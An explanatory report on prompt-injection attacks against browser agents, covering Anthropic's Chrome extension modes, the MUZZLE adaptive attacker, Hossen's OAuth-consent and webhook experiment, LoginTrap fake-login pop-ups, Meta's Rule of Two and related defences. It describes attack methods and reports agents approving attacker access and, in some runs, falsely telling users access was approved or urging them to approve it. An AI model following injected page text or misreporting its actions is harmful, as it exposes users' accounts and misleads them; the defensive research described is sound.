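In "Skip all approvals" mode, formerly called "Act without asking", Claude does not pause for the user's approval, and no classifier checks its actions. Anthropic tells people to use the mode only when they completely trust everything involved in the task, which a task on the open web can hardly meet. The side panel keeps the user's last choice for future sessions, so someone who picks this mode for one harmless errand will still be in it the next time they open their email.

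Anthropic's rates of 0 and 0.3 percent apply only with the classifier on, so they don't cover Skip. The probes may still run in Skip, because Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content, but it has published no rate for Opus 5 with probes alone. The nearest figure is 3.8 percent, with no safeguards. A user in Skip should probably assume a rate close to that, because the 2025 probes helped Opus 4.5 so little. There is no published rate for manual approval either, and it would depend heavily on who was approving.

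The guide also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. This seems to conflict with Skip, which never pauses to ask. Another list bans some actions entirely, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Its last entry is "Completing instructions from emails or web content", which is essentially what an agent does when an injection succeeds. That entry can only describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, because the attack rates measure how often Claude follows such instructions anyway. The guide doesn't make clear whether anything firmer than training enforces the ban on purchases, which matters most to users in Skip.

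Anthropic's safety advice is more cautious than its test results might suggest. The company strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or interact with sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, the restriction on personal information rules out almost any inbox. Yet in announcing general availability, Anthropic promotes the extension for use on internal dashboards and vendor portals through the user's existing logins. Under the safety advice, users are also responsible for whatever Claude does in their name, including purchases, even though Claude is never supposed to make them.

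Approvals can also help against threats other than web pages. Manifold Security reported in 2026 that a malicious extension in the same browser could start tasks in Claude. Travis Media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026) notes that these tasks still bring up the confirmation screen if the user has approvals on.

### An attacker that learns from its failures

In its product evaluations, Anthropic chose the attacks, ran the tests and graded the results. Outside researchers have mostly tested other agents, but their work shows what a company's own tests can miss.

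Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, built an automated attacker for web agents. The team, from Northeastern University and the browser maker Mozilla, ran it in a sandbox of linked web applications that imitate services such as email, shopping and social networks. MUZZLE works in three phases:

1. It watches the agent do an ordinary task and ranks the parts of each page by how much attention the agent gives them and how easily an attacker could write there.
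2. It writes an instruction to fit the most promising place, using what it has recorded of the agent's reasoning.
3. It runs the whole task again with the instruction in place. If the attack fails, it works out why and tries a new instruction or a new place.

MUZZLE found 44 distinct attacks on four applications, across ten malicious goals. The attacks targeted three language models running in two agent harnesses. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, as in the Comet and Zenity demonstrations. MUZZLE also found a phishing scheme tailored to agents.

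The figure of 44 is a count of attacks, not a rate, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages. It matters more to a user that MUZZLE's attacker tests attacks privately on its own copy of the agent, where it can intercept the traffic between the agent and its model. All the failed attempts happen there, so the user encounters only an attack that has already worked. To deploy it, the attacker needs only an ordinary account that can post a comment or send a message.

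The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports tests of the model on computer use, where it operates a graphical interface through screenshots. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a constrained coding environment, 200 attempts against the same model all failed.

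### The software around the model

The gap between coding and computer use suggests that a model's resistance depends heavily on the setting where it runs. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running seven language models in six configurations of open-source harness. The tests included 158 prompt injection tasks and 187 tasks with deceptive page design, such as pop-ups and pre-selected options. The attacks were fixed in advance, and each agent completed one run per task.

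An agent can also "resist" an attack because it is too clumsy to carry it out. The team therefore paired every attack with a harmless task that needed the same clicks and typing. If the agent failed the attack and the harmless task, they dropped the case. With $S$ for successful attacks and $D$ for attacks that failed although the agent could do the harmless version, their rate is

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

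The prompt injection rate depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the seven models, it ranged from 8 percent in the Skyvern 1.0 harness to 49 percent in SeeAct. The models' rates, averaged over the harnesses, ranged only from 28 to 38 percent. A newer version of a harness wasn't necessarily safer. Skyvern 2.0 completed more tasks than any other harness, but its injection rate was 40 percent.

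Opus 4.5, one of the seven models, had an injection rate of 36 percent across these harnesses. Its published rates are therefore 1.4, 8.0, 16.7, 17.6 and 36 percent. Part of the spread comes from what Wu and colleagues count as an attack. Some of their tasks contain no injected instruction, only a page that gives the agent a chance to do something unwise. In one, a course selection form includes a credit card field, which an agent may fill in simply because it is there. In SeeAct, attacks without injections succeeded about as often as those with them. The team suspects that an obvious injection sometimes makes the model more cautious, while an unnecessary form field does not. A test that used only injections would miss this kind of mistake.

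The study also covered two commercial systems. Claude Computer Use, running the small model Haiku 4.5, had an attack rate of 17 percent for injections and 22 percent for deceptive design. Gemini Computer Use had rates of 14 and 26 percent. Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025 and Claude Computer Use is not the Chrome extension, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for Opus 5. No outsider has yet published an attack rate for the current extension, with its probes and classifier on, against an attacker like MUZZLE. Zenity, an outside company, successfully attacked Claude in Chrome, but that was a demonstration, with no count of failed attempts.

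### What a 1 percent rate would mean

Suppose that an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. This number and all the other inputs in the calculation below are invented, to show how the parts fit together. If a user's agent meets 100 hostile pages and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63 percent. A rate that sounds small is no protection for an agent that meets hostile pages regularly.

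Most agents don't. Say that a task involves reading 50 pages and that one page in 1,000 is hostile. The agent then meets a hostile page in roughly one task out of 20, and the attack works in one of every hundred such meetings:

$$50 \times \frac{1}{1000} \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{2000}$$

At a rate of one hijacking per 2,000 tasks, someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day would expect nearly two hijackings a year. If each hijacking cost $2,000, the average loss would be $1 per task, which the user could weigh against the time saved.

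The estimated hijacking rate is proportional to each input. It falls to one in about 6,700 tasks with Fable 5's attack success rate of 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent, and rises to one in about 530 with the 3.8 percent rate for Opus 5 without safeguards. If hostile pages were as rare as injections were in the October 2025 web crawl, at one page in 124,000, the 1 percent rate would mean one hijacking in about 250,000 tasks.

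Users can do little about any of those numbers, but they can partly control how much they could lose. A user whose agent works in a signed-out browser has almost nothing to lose, whatever the attack rate. If the agent can open a mailbox that receives password resets for all the user's other accounts, $2,000 may be far too low an estimate of the loss. At $50,000 per hijacking, the average loss is $25 per task, which is more than most errands are worth. That average comes from a very small share of users losing $50,000 each while the rest lose nothing.

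### Targeted attacks and shared weaknesses

The figure of one in 1,000 depends on hostile pages being scattered at random across the web. If a fraudster emails someone whose agent reads the inbox every morning, the agent will read the message. At the same invented 1 percent rate, the chance of a hijacking is then one in 100 for that task, 20 times the earlier figure. Ten different messages would raise it to nearly 10 percent if their chances were independent.

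The 1 percent success rate would also soon be too low. It is an average over many attacks, most of which fail, and an attacker who tests attacks beforehand, as MUZZLE does, will send one of the few that work. If the chosen message succeeds half the time, the expected loss on that morning's task is $1,000 instead of $1.

The other weak assumption is that attempts are independent. A model that falls for a page once is likely to fall for it again. In Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38 percent of cases after 10 attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts helped less against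 those.

In the extreme case, 1 percent of attacks always work and the rest never do. An agent that met the same attack 100 times would then have a 1 percent chance of being hijacked at all, compared with 63 percent if each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of working. But if the attack was one that works, the agent would be hijacked all 100 times, so the expected number of hijackings is one in both cases.

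This kind of correlation lowers a single user's chance of ever being hit, but it is more dangerous for users as a whole because everyone using a product shares the same few models, probes and classifiers. An attack that gets past one person's copy will probably get past most others until the company notices and releases a fix. Months without a reported loss would therefore be weak evidence that the next month will pass without one.

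## An experiment in which agents approved account access for a stranger

If a hijacked agent lets a stranger's app read the user's mailbox, the app can keep reading long after the agent has finished, whereas one bad purchase loses the user only its price. Zenity's attack on Atlas created this kind of lasting access. A study from October 2026 counted how often agents grant it and tested a defence that works even when the agent has been fooled.

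### Access grants and webhooks

Many services let users connect other companies' apps to their accounts. A travel app may ask to read a user's email to find flight bookings, for example. Such requests commonly use a standard called OAuth. The app (the "client" in OAuth) sends the user to the service, which shows a consent screen with the app's name and the scope, meaning the permissions it requests. If the user clicks "Allow", the service gives the app a credential called a token. The app presents the token each time it requests data and never receives the user's password.

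A webhook is an address to which a service keeps sending an account's data, usually whenever something new happens in the account. A company might register one so that its accounting software receives every new invoice. An attacker who gets their own address registered receives the same data.

Criminals already trick people into granting access. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attacks since late 2025 on prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers pose as officials or journalists and send a link to a legitimate provider's permission screen. A victim who clicks "Allow" gives the attacker's app access to the account without a password or second login factor. The app's access token still works after a password change, so the victim has to remove the app in the account's security settings.

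An agent in a signed-in session can click "Allow" when an app requests access to the user's accounts. IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company SquareX in which a user asked the AI browser Comet to research and compile data for a project. During the task, a file-sharing app requested access to the user's Google account and email, and Comet allowed it. The demonstration showed that a shipped product could make this mistake, but it didn't measure how often this happens.

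### The two scenarios

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, measured the mistake on a purpose-built test site, with two kinds of task.

In the consent scenario, the user asks only for a summary of a page. The attacker has added a two-sentence note to the page, presenting approval of an access request as a step towards the summary. The request is on a different site and comes from a third party's app. In the webhook scenario, the user asks the agent to do some setup work, and the guide on the page gives the attacker's address as the place to send the account's billing data. The attacker can only write text on the page, and neither note tells the agent to ignore its task.

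The agent ran on Browser Use, an open-source harness, and received each page as text, without screenshots. Its prompt contained nothing about security. Hossen ran the agent in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Alongside the attacks, the experiment included three kinds of control run. In the benign runs, the agent had the same task but a harmless page. In the authorised runs, the user's task named the app and account, or the webhook address, so the agent was right to go ahead. In the near-miss runs, the task named one account and the page requested access to another. Without the authorised and near-miss runs, a defence that blocked every request would have appeared to make no mistakes.

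| Runs | Number | Agent sent the request | Action completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Attack, model told the policy | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Attack, service checks the request | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Benign page | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Authorised task, service checks the request | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Near miss, Haiku 4.5, service checks the request | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Near miss, GPT-5.5, service checks the request | 8 | 0 | 0 |

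Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in every attack run, granting access 53 times and registering a webhook 20 times. It granted access even though the consent screen always displayed a scope containing the word "privileged" and, in ten cases, also included an instruction to review the details before approving.

The benign runs suggest that the note caused the approvals. This control is weak in the consent version, because the harmless page had no link to the access request and the agent had no obvious way to reach it. The webhook version is more convincing, because the harmless guide still linked to the settings page and the agent didn't try to register anything in any of the 20 runs.

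The 73 successes came from only two notes, one per scenario, so they are closer to two attacks repeated many times than to 73 different attacks. The result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's much lower rates for Opus 5, because those are averages over many attacks and Opus 5 is a newer and larger model. In smaller tests on a differently labelled version of the site, Hossen found that the rate varied with the model and the note. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved access in 4 of 10 runs. When a less direct note appeared in small print, Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

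### Telling the model the policy

A developer's easiest defence is to add a rule to the model's prompt. Hossen told Haiku 4.5 in its prompt that only the user's task could authorise access, that page text was untrusted and that consent screens were sensitive. Seven of ten consent attacks still worked. The instruction also had a small drawback, since one of ten authorised grants did not go through.

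Ten runs are too few to show that the instruction helped at all. The attack failed in three of the 20 runs, all three with the instruction. If the instruction had no effect, all three failures would still fall in that group by chance about one time in ten.

On the other version of the site, only one of ten attacks worked when the model had the same instruction, so the instruction looked like a strong defence. But this version marked the note as untrusted in the page's code, used the words "OAuth consent" and "Authorize app", and had web addresses that named each party's role. The model may have been reacting to those cues, which an attacker would have no reason to supply. A developer who tested only on this version would have badly overestimated the protection.

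The instruction also left the model to judge whether the user's task required the approval, and the note was written to make the approval seem necessary.

### How the authority envelope works

Hossen's alternative leaves that judgement to the service. The authority envelope is a short list of what the user's task permits, and the service checks each request against it:

1. Before the agent opens a page, a simple program reads the user's task and records the app and account it names, or the webhook address. If the task names neither, the envelope is empty.
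2. The service receives the envelope directly. Nothing on a page, and nothing the model writes, can change it.
3. The agent works as usual, and may be misled into sending a request.
4. The service compares the request with the envelope and completes it only if they match.

In some runs Hossen wrote the envelope into the test's configuration instead of extracting it from the task. The comparison was the same either way. For an access grant, let $E$ be the set of permitted pairs of app and account. A request for app $c$, account $a$ and scope $s$ succeeds only if

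$$(c, a) \in E \quad \text{and} \quad s = s_0$$

where $s_0$ is the scope that the service showed on the consent screen. For a webhook, the submitted address must match the permitted one character for character.

A request for a summary names no app, so $E$ is empty and the service refuses every grant. In the 70 attack runs with this check in place, the agents made 103 requests, often trying again after a refusal, and the service rejected them all. The action went through in all 73 authorised runs.

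The zero in the attack runs follows almost directly from the design, because the envelope was empty and the test site offered no other way to perform the action. The more informative result is that the agents sent the request every time, so the check worked even though they were as thoroughly misled as before. The check also interfered little with the user's task in those runs. In 39 of the 40 runs for which Hossen reports it, the agent still gave an answer on the right topic, though the test was only whether the answer contained one of a few expected words.

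Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy would have gone further, giving the agent a permission that worked only for the one authorised grant. Under Hossen's scheme, the agent can still do anything the signed-in session allows, except at the single point where the service restricts it, so an attacker could still steer the agent to another page that has a similar effect and no check. Other researchers have proposed fixing an agent's whole plan in advance, rather than the terms of one action.

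### A request that differs in one field

In the near-miss runs, the user's task authorised an app called the export connector to access an account named Billing Workspace Archive. The envelope was therefore

$$E = \{(\text{export connector}, \text{Billing Workspace Archive})\}$$

The page asked for access to a different account:

$$(c, a) = (\text{export connector}, \text{Billing Workspace})$$

The app matches but the account doesn't, so the pair is not in $E$ and the service refuses.

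Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, 13 times in total, and the service rejected each request. GPT-5.5 sent nothing in eight runs, and it explained in its final answers that the two names did not match. An envelope that listed only the app would have allowed Haiku 4.5's approvals.

A person could make Haiku's mistake too, because the app is the one the user wanted to connect, the account name looks familiar, and only one word is missing. Asking the user to confirm would probably protect less here than in the consent attack, where the user had asked only for a summary.

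### The agent passes the request to its user

In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked the consent attack, the agent's final answer listed approving the access request as a next step for the user. In two more, it falsely stated that the access had been approved. None of the answers described the note's request as outside the task.

Hossen compares these answers to the lure in consent phishing, except that they come from the user's own assistant. A user who followed the advice would click "Allow" themselves, and the service would have no reason to reject the approval.

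An agent's claim that something needs approval is therefore poor evidence that it does. Hossen recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly, and that developers treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page. Developers should treat any explanation the agent writes in an approval prompt the same way.

### From the test site to real services

All the runs used a server that Hossen operated, with invented accounts and no login step. Unlike some real services, the server never asked users to log in again before they granted access. GitHub's *Sudo mode* requires users who are already signed in to authenticate again before they authorise a third-party app or create a webhook, which covers both of Hossen's scenarios.

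That extra step might have stopped many of the attacks, but an agent could sometimes get past it. After one successful check, GitHub allows sensitive actions for two hours without another check, and each such action restarts the two-hour period. An agent working in the same session during that time would presumably see no prompt. Some users can also confirm with a code sent by email, which an agent with access to the mailbox could fetch, as Comet did in Brave's demonstration. Confirming with a passkey or the mobile app would be harder for an agent to do alone.

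The envelope depends on a program that can interpret the user's task correctly. Hossen's program recognised only two forms of authorised request and treated every other sentence as permitting nothing. People rarely phrase requests in such fixed forms. A program that interpreted free-form requests would sometimes block actions the user wanted or permit ones the user didn't want.

Some tasks are too vague for any program to turn into an envelope. If a user asks the agent to complete whatever setup steps a guide lists, the task contains no webhook address, and the service rejects the registration even if the guide is legitimate. The user then has to restate the task with the address in it. Hossen did not measure how often this would happen. The user might also copy the address from the guide. If an attacker wrote the guide, the envelope would contain the attacker's address, and the service would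 accept it.

The scope is another weak point. In the test, each request had a single scope already held by the server, and nothing checked it against the user's task. In real OAuth, the app chooses which scope to request. Hossen notes that a deployed envelope would also have to name the scope, because otherwise an app meant to read one calendar could request access to the whole mailbox.

Services would also have to recognise that an agent was controlling the session and receive the envelope through a channel that web pages could not write to. Standards for this are at an early stage. In the spring of 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still collecting comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). An August draft from the IETF, *Authorization use cases* (2026), separates a general permission from proof that the user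 agreed to the exact details of one action, and an envelope would need something like that proof.

A company that runs agents on its own internal applications could adopt the scheme sooner, because it controls both the agents and the applications. For webhooks, the agent's browser could make the comparison itself, since the outgoing request contains the full address. For access grants, the service has to help, because only it has the details of the pending request.

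### Pages that ask the agent to log in

Agents can also give away access by typing a password into the wrong page. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a page could get an agent to log in during a task that didn't require it.

The team copied 80 real web pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites and paired them with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. Each copy had a pop-up that presented login as required to continue, with a link to a fake login page and a close button. An automated process tailored the pop-up's text to the page without using information about the user's task or which agent would visit. An attack counted as successful only if the agent entered private data on the fake login page.

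The agents ran in Browser Use with one of four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, they followed the login link in 93 percent of tasks and entered private data in 86 percent. Every page worked at least once against every model within nine attempts.

When an agent opened the login page but gave nothing away, it was generally because it filled in the form incompletely, stopped early or went back to the original task, not because it recognised the trap. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 finished the form most consistently once they reached it. Guo and colleagues suggest that being better at completing tasks can make an agent more vulnerable here, because it treats the login as one more step.

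The team then kept GPT-4o as the model and varied the harness. Success rates across three harnesses ranged from 68 to 89 percent and averaged 79 percent. Instructions in the task, instructions in the system prompt and supervision of the agent's actions all reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

The researchers measured these rates after putting invented personal data in each agent's instructions and directing the agent to a copied page. A real attacker would first have to get an agent to visit the page. Several of the models were also old by August 2026. Each run was limited to five steps, which may have cut some attacks short.

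This attack depends mainly on the agent having passwords, which a user can withhold. Browserbase, which makes browsers for AI agents, has worked with the password manager 1Password on a login system for this purpose. According to IT Brew, the agent can request access to a listed site, a person approves the request, and the agent never receives the password. A fake login page would presumably not be on the list, and the agent would have no password to enter there. However, the agent must not have access to the password manager itself, since Zenity's attack on Comet took the contents of an unlocked 1Password vault.

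This arrangement would not have prevented the approvals in Hossen's experiment, where the agent needed only a signed-in session.

### Why a person should approve standing access

An access grant is a strong candidate for human approval because the damage continues until somebody notices. A user can revoke the grant later but can't take back the messages the app has already copied. Reviewing the agent's work afterward is also unreliable if the reviewer relies on the agent's own summary. In the runs without defenses, the agents reported the approval as part of the work they did for the user.

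Government cybersecurity agencies give similar advice in joint guidance on AI agents. They say a person should sign off on high-impact actions, and system designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are, according to CyberScoop. TechInformed reports that the guidance also covers actions that are difficult to reverse. In Hossen's experiment, the agent would have been a bad judge of when to ask a person, because the note had made approving access look routine.

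Anthropic's own rule on authorisations in Claude in Chrome applies even on sites where the user has chosen to always allow actions. The interruptions should be tolerable, because most people presumably connect new apps much less often than they send messages or fill in forms.

A user's approval does not by itself make access safe, since the FBI's warning is about people who clicked "Allow" themselves. The user needs to check that the app, the account and the scope match what they set out to do, using the service's own screen and not the agent's description. If they had no plan to connect an app, they should refuse. For a webhook, they also need to get the correct address from somewhere other than the page the agent was reading.

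## Meta's rule for when a person must approve

An agent's request for standing access is one clear case for asking a person. In October 2025 Meta published a more general test, which depends on what the agent can read, reach and do while it works. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these powers in one session:

- **Untrusted input:** it processes content that an attacker could have written, such as email from strangers or pages on the open web.
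- **Private access:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **Outside action:** it can change something, such as a booking or an account setting, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three powers in one session, Meta's rule is that the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". A new session starts when the agent gets a fresh context window, the text that the model works from. A person doesn't have to watch the whole task, since one approval before an email goes out can be enough. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

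### The warning behind the rule

Meta took the idea partly from a rule that Google's Chrome team uses for code that handles untrustworthy input, and partly from Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent with three abilities: reading the user's private data, taking in text that strangers may have written, and sending information out. In Brave's demonstration, Comet had all three: access to the user's mailbox, exposure to a stranger's comment and the ability to post on Reddit.

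The trifecta warning covers only data theft, so it doesn't apply when an injected comment makes an agent delete files or change a delivery address, because no data leaves the account. Meta's rule covers these attacks because it counts any change as outside action. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this as a neat solution to the gap in the original warning.

Willison told users to avoid the combination entirely. He was writing for people who connect tools from different companies, and no single vendor can make those setups safe. Meta was writing for developers and accepts the combination if a person or another reliable method checks the agent's actions.

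Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, largely because of *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues. They attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt after each failure, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Newer models resist injections better, but the paper is a good reason not to base an agent's powers on a low published attack success rate.

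### Four tasks under the rule

| Task | Powers it uses | How to stay within the rule | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare products while signed out | Untrusted input, outside action | Keep the agent signed out | Member prices, order history, a saved basket |
| Summarise an inbox | Untrusted input, private access | Block sending, deleting and web requests | Following links, unsubscribing, filing messages |
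| Reply to email | All three | Approve each draft | Replies while the user is away |
| Book travel from a signed-in account | All three | Approve each reservation and payment | A cheap fare that sells out before the user answers |

An agent that compares products resembles one of Meta's examples, a research assistant that runs in a browser with no saved sessions. The assistant can visit any site and fill in forms, but it has no account to misuse. Meta also recommends limiting the private information such an agent receives and telling the user how the agent might share it, which matters because agents in the LoginTrap experiment typed personal data from their instructions into fake login pages.

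Summarising an inbox needs only two powers, but an ordinary browser agent would do it with all three. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that tools for viewing and clicking are enough for such an agent to meet all of Willison's conditions. It is also hard to remove the agent's power of outside action by blocking individual clicks, because the same kind of click can open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. When the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. Willison notes that even loading an image can send stolen data to an attacker's server. A summariser without the power of outside action would probably need a read-only connection to the mailbox and no browser.

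Meta describes several options for an agent that replies to email. The agent could read only mail from trusted senders, but then new customers would get no answer. It could send replies only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. It could also work without private data, for instance in a test environment, but that wouldn't help someone with real mail to answer. Approving drafts restricts the agent least, because it still reads the mail and writes the replies.

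Meta's travel assistant asks the user to confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. It visits only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has built itself, because an agent can hide private data in an address. A user might reduce the number of confirmations by splitting the task. One signed-out session finds flights, the user chooses a flight, and a fresh session books it from the account. The split protects the user only if no text from the first session reaches the second, because the agent's notes can contain an instruction from a travel blog.

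### When agents pass text to each other

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested this problem on a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. (seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that lets developers fix in advance which tools each agent can reach.) One agent reads suppliers' email but cannot see the firm's records or pay anyone. Another can see the bank balance and make payments but never opens the mailbox. Each agent complies with Meta's rule when a developer checks them one at a time.

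They also give each other work and share a ledger, so text from an email can spread. Let $R(U)$ be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, $R(P)$ the set that private data can reach, and $C$ the set of agents capable of outside action. The team breaks the rule if at least one agent belongs to all three sets:

$$R(U) \cap R(P) \cap C \neq \varnothing$$

Four of the five agents did. Alhindi then sent the team a malicious email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. Later payments would have used the account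 now on the list.

The fix replaced the email agent with a small program, with no language model, that extracts four fields from each invoice. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. The rates come from one team, one email and one older model, GPT-4o mini, so they are weak evidence about other systems. The path the text took is a more general problem. A trusted-senders rule would also have let this email in.

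The same thing can happen to a single agent over time, as it did with the false browsing history Zenity planted. A new session clears the context window but doesn't remove untrusted text that the agent will read again.

### Harm with only two powers

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of powers as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

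Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that private access includes access to any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. An agent without private access can make changes and communicate freely, but it can't do either with a system that matters to the user's security. Ayzenberg gave the example of an agent in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

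The new label is more accurate, but the reply answers the objection mostly by definition. If an agent can do serious harm through a system, the system counts as sensitive, so the agent had all three powers after all. A developer therefore has to work out what could go wrong before counting powers. For example, a public comment form may look harmless, but an agent could use it to post something defamatory under the user's name.

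The other pairs also leave risks. An agent that only reads and summarises an inbox can still pass on a false phone number for the user's bank. In Hossen's experiment, agents that the service had blocked from granting access often told the user to approve it instead, so the user in effect supplied the power the agent lacked. An agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong file. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or misinformation in their answers, so it is best read as a minimum for preventing the worst results of an injection.

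### What the person approving needs to see

Meta doesn't specify what information an approval request must show the supervisor, such as the recipient, the full price or the page that prompted the action. In its email example, a person validates the contents of the draft, and in its travel example, the user confirms the action. Meta does note that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning.

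Another of Alhindi's experiments suggests why those details matter. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in simulated banking and workplace-chat tasks. Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7 percent of the time when it could call only the functions its task needed. With this limit, the agent also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack, 58 percent instead of 68. There were only 37 tasks, so that difference could be due to chance.

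Every attack that still worked used a function the task needed. About half used the function for sending money, which the agent had so it could pay a bill, and named the attacker as the recipient. A user who had asked the agent to pay the bill would expect a payment request, so a prompt with only "Allow this payment?" would not help them spot the attack. They would need the recipient's name and account, and some way to compare both with a source other than the page or email the agent had just read.

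Meta hopes that "oversight agents" could eventually replace human supervisors for some tasks that run in the background, where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An oversight agent would have to be harder to mislead than the agent it supervises, which is difficult if both read the same web page.

Meta's own personal agent, Muse, now raises this question. When Muse launched in September 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the agent can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for the user. Those jobs can easily require all three powers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can see Muse's browser. They can therefore supervise it, but they have little reason to keep watching an agent designed to work on its own for long periods.

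### Blocking agents altogether

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner gave stricter advice, telling companies to block AI browsers for now. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which include prompt injection, stolen credentials and sensitive company data going to outside AI services. Other reasons involve no attacker, such as that an agent might book the wrong flights or an employee might have the browser complete their security training for them. Gartner expects agents' mistakes to remain a concern and says companies with a low tolerance for risk may need to keep the block for longer.

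According to Briefly's *Block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future*, a company can still approve an AI browser if it assesses the AI service behind it and accepts the risk. Gartner says the company should still teach employees that anything they are viewing could go to that service, so they shouldn't have highly sensitive data open in the tab while the AI is working.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reaches a similar conclusion because some risk remains after every defence, so an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate that risk. David C also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

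Taken literally, this is much stricter than Meta's rule. A stranger who sends an email has no right to read the rest of the inbox, so after opening that email the agent couldn't read the others either. Even for the inbox summary, the agent would have to handle each message in isolation. The Record reports that the person who proposed the idea acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

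Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and that companies should assess specific AI services instead. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) argues that agents are already part of Slack, Zoom and Google Workspace, which few companies could give up. A company that blocks Comet may therefore still have an agent reading its email. Meta's rule is more useful here than a list of forbidden browsers because it applies to any software with the same powers.

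OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) argues for deploying agents within set limits. A valid login shows that an agent can enter a system but not what it is authorised to do there, so security teams have to check that separately. OpenAI sells agents to enterprises, but Hossen's experiment supports the same point.

A limit can also restrict a power without removing it. Meng and colleagues built a browser extension that checks the requests an agent's clicks send to a website. It could, for example, let the agent check out on Amazon only if the total is below $50. The extension blocked prompt injection attacks in a benchmark and added 7.25 to 15 percent to response times. It needs websites, or someone else, to publish a description of what each request does. It also doesn't track whether text on a page caused a request, so under the $50 limit an attacker could still get the agent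 to buy the wrong $40 item, though not a $2,000 laptop.

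## From Operator to Dots: which actions OpenAI leaves to the user

Developers can use Meta's rule to identify which combination of powers requires a person's involvement, but not which clicks that person should decide. OpenAI has chosen which actions to leave to the user in four products, starting with Operator, a browser agent it released as a research preview in January 2025. In July 2025 it combined Operator's browser with a research tool to make ChatGPT agent. It released the Atlas browser in October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026. Dots, assistants that keep working between conversations, launched on 29 September 2026, and since 2 December they have also been available to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

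### Four products and their rules

For its first rules, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. In an example from OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator could search for shoes and go to the checkout by itself, but it was supposed to ask before completing the purchase. It was also supposed to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered some tasks, such as trading stocks, too risky to allow even with approval.

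These rules apply to an action regardless of what prompted it. The agent should ask the user before making a purchase, whether the idea came from the user or from a comment on a web page. This helps against prompt injection because nobody has to detect the attack.

| Product | Did alone | Asked first | Did only while watched | Refused or left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
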